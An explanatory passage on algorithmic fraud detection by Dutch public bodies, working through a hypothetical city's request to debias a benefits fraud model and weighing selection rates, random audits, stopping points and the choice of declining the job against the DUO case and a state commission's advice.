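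Weerts is undecided about using algorithms to detect fraud. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with the university's news site, Cursor, Weerts partly agrees with Amnesty International that the Dutch government has handled these systems so badly that it might do better to stop using them. But Weerts is "still an engineer at heart" and thinks algorithmic fraud detection should be possible in some cases, though doing it properly might cost so much that the money would be better spent on preventing fraud.

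### A request to debias a fraud model

A hypothetical Dutch city pays benefits to 20,000 people, half of them born abroad. Its fraud model flags 500 people born in the Netherlands and 1,000 born abroad. The city asks a university researcher to remove the bias within three months.

The quickest fix is to raise the cut-off for people born abroad until the model flags 500 of them. This would equalise the selection rates, but it could break the law, because Dutch organisations may use a protected characteristic as a criterion only in exceptional cases. It could also leave the wrong people under suspicion. Weerts gives the example of a system that treats honest mistakes as fraud, which disadvantages people whose first language isn't Dutch. A model trained on records from such a system may give its highest scores to the people who make the most mistakes, and they would be the last to benefit from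 a higher cut-off.

A researcher who wants to claim less would report the two selection rates, 5% and 10%, and not call any version of the model "debiased". The researcher would ask the city to check a random sample, say 1,000 people from each group, to estimate error rates. If 3% of them had committed fraud, the sample would include about 970 honest people from each group, enough to measure false positive rates to within about two percentage points. With only about 30 cases of fraud from each group, the estimated share of fraud that the model catches could be off by 17 points or more in either direction.

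To study the whole office, the researcher would ask why people born abroad get higher scores and what happens to them after a flag. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, shows why this matters. Its staff made home visits to check whether students who claimed the grant for living away from home actually did. According to an audit that Weerts cites, they picked students with a non-European migration background for these visits six times as often as other students. Adjusting an algorithm's cut-off would not have changed how staff made those choices. In the invented city, the researcher might find that a clearer form in several languages prevents most of the mistakes. The city could then follow Green by letting people correct a mistake without a penalty and using software to find those who need help with the form.

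The researcher would also compare using the model with not using one. *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a Dutch state commission's report, criticizes data-driven profiling by government. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission wants the government to stop such profiling and check either a random selection of people or everyone. The commission also found that DUO had not looked hard enough for alternatives to its algorithm.

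With stopping points, the city would agree in writing, before seeing any results, to drop the model if it found fraud no more often than random checks did, or if nobody could justify or remove the over-selection. A researcher who wanted to expose the problem would publish the finding that the records do not separate mistakes from fraud. One who refused the job would, if possible, explain why in public.

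The researcher can't follow all of this advice at once:

- The random sample means checking 2,000 people, more than the 1,500 the model flags, and nearly all of them will be honest. Someone who objects to groundless suspicion has reason to object to the sample too, though a review of existing files would intrude less than a home visit.
- Publishing requires data that only the city has, and the city may demand secrecy in return. By refusing the job, the researcher keeps the freedom to speak but loses the evidence.
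- Closing the gap may help people born abroad now, but it also removes the fact most likely to get the press and the city council interested.
- Clearer forms and gentler penalties might do the most good, but the city asked for a new model in three months.

The best course is probably to offer a diagnosis instead of the repair, if the researcher may publish it and the city agrees to the stopping points first. If the city refuses, the researcher has good reason to decline, because the work would then mainly provide a reassuring number.

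If the model is already in use, people born abroad shouldn't have to wait for the diagnosis. The city could suspend the model or raise the cut-off for everyone. Suppose a higher cut-off reduced the flags to 100 people born in the Netherlands and 200 born elsewhere. The ratio between the groups would still be two to one, so a toolkit that reported only the ratio would show no improvement, even though 1,200 fewer people would be under suspicion.
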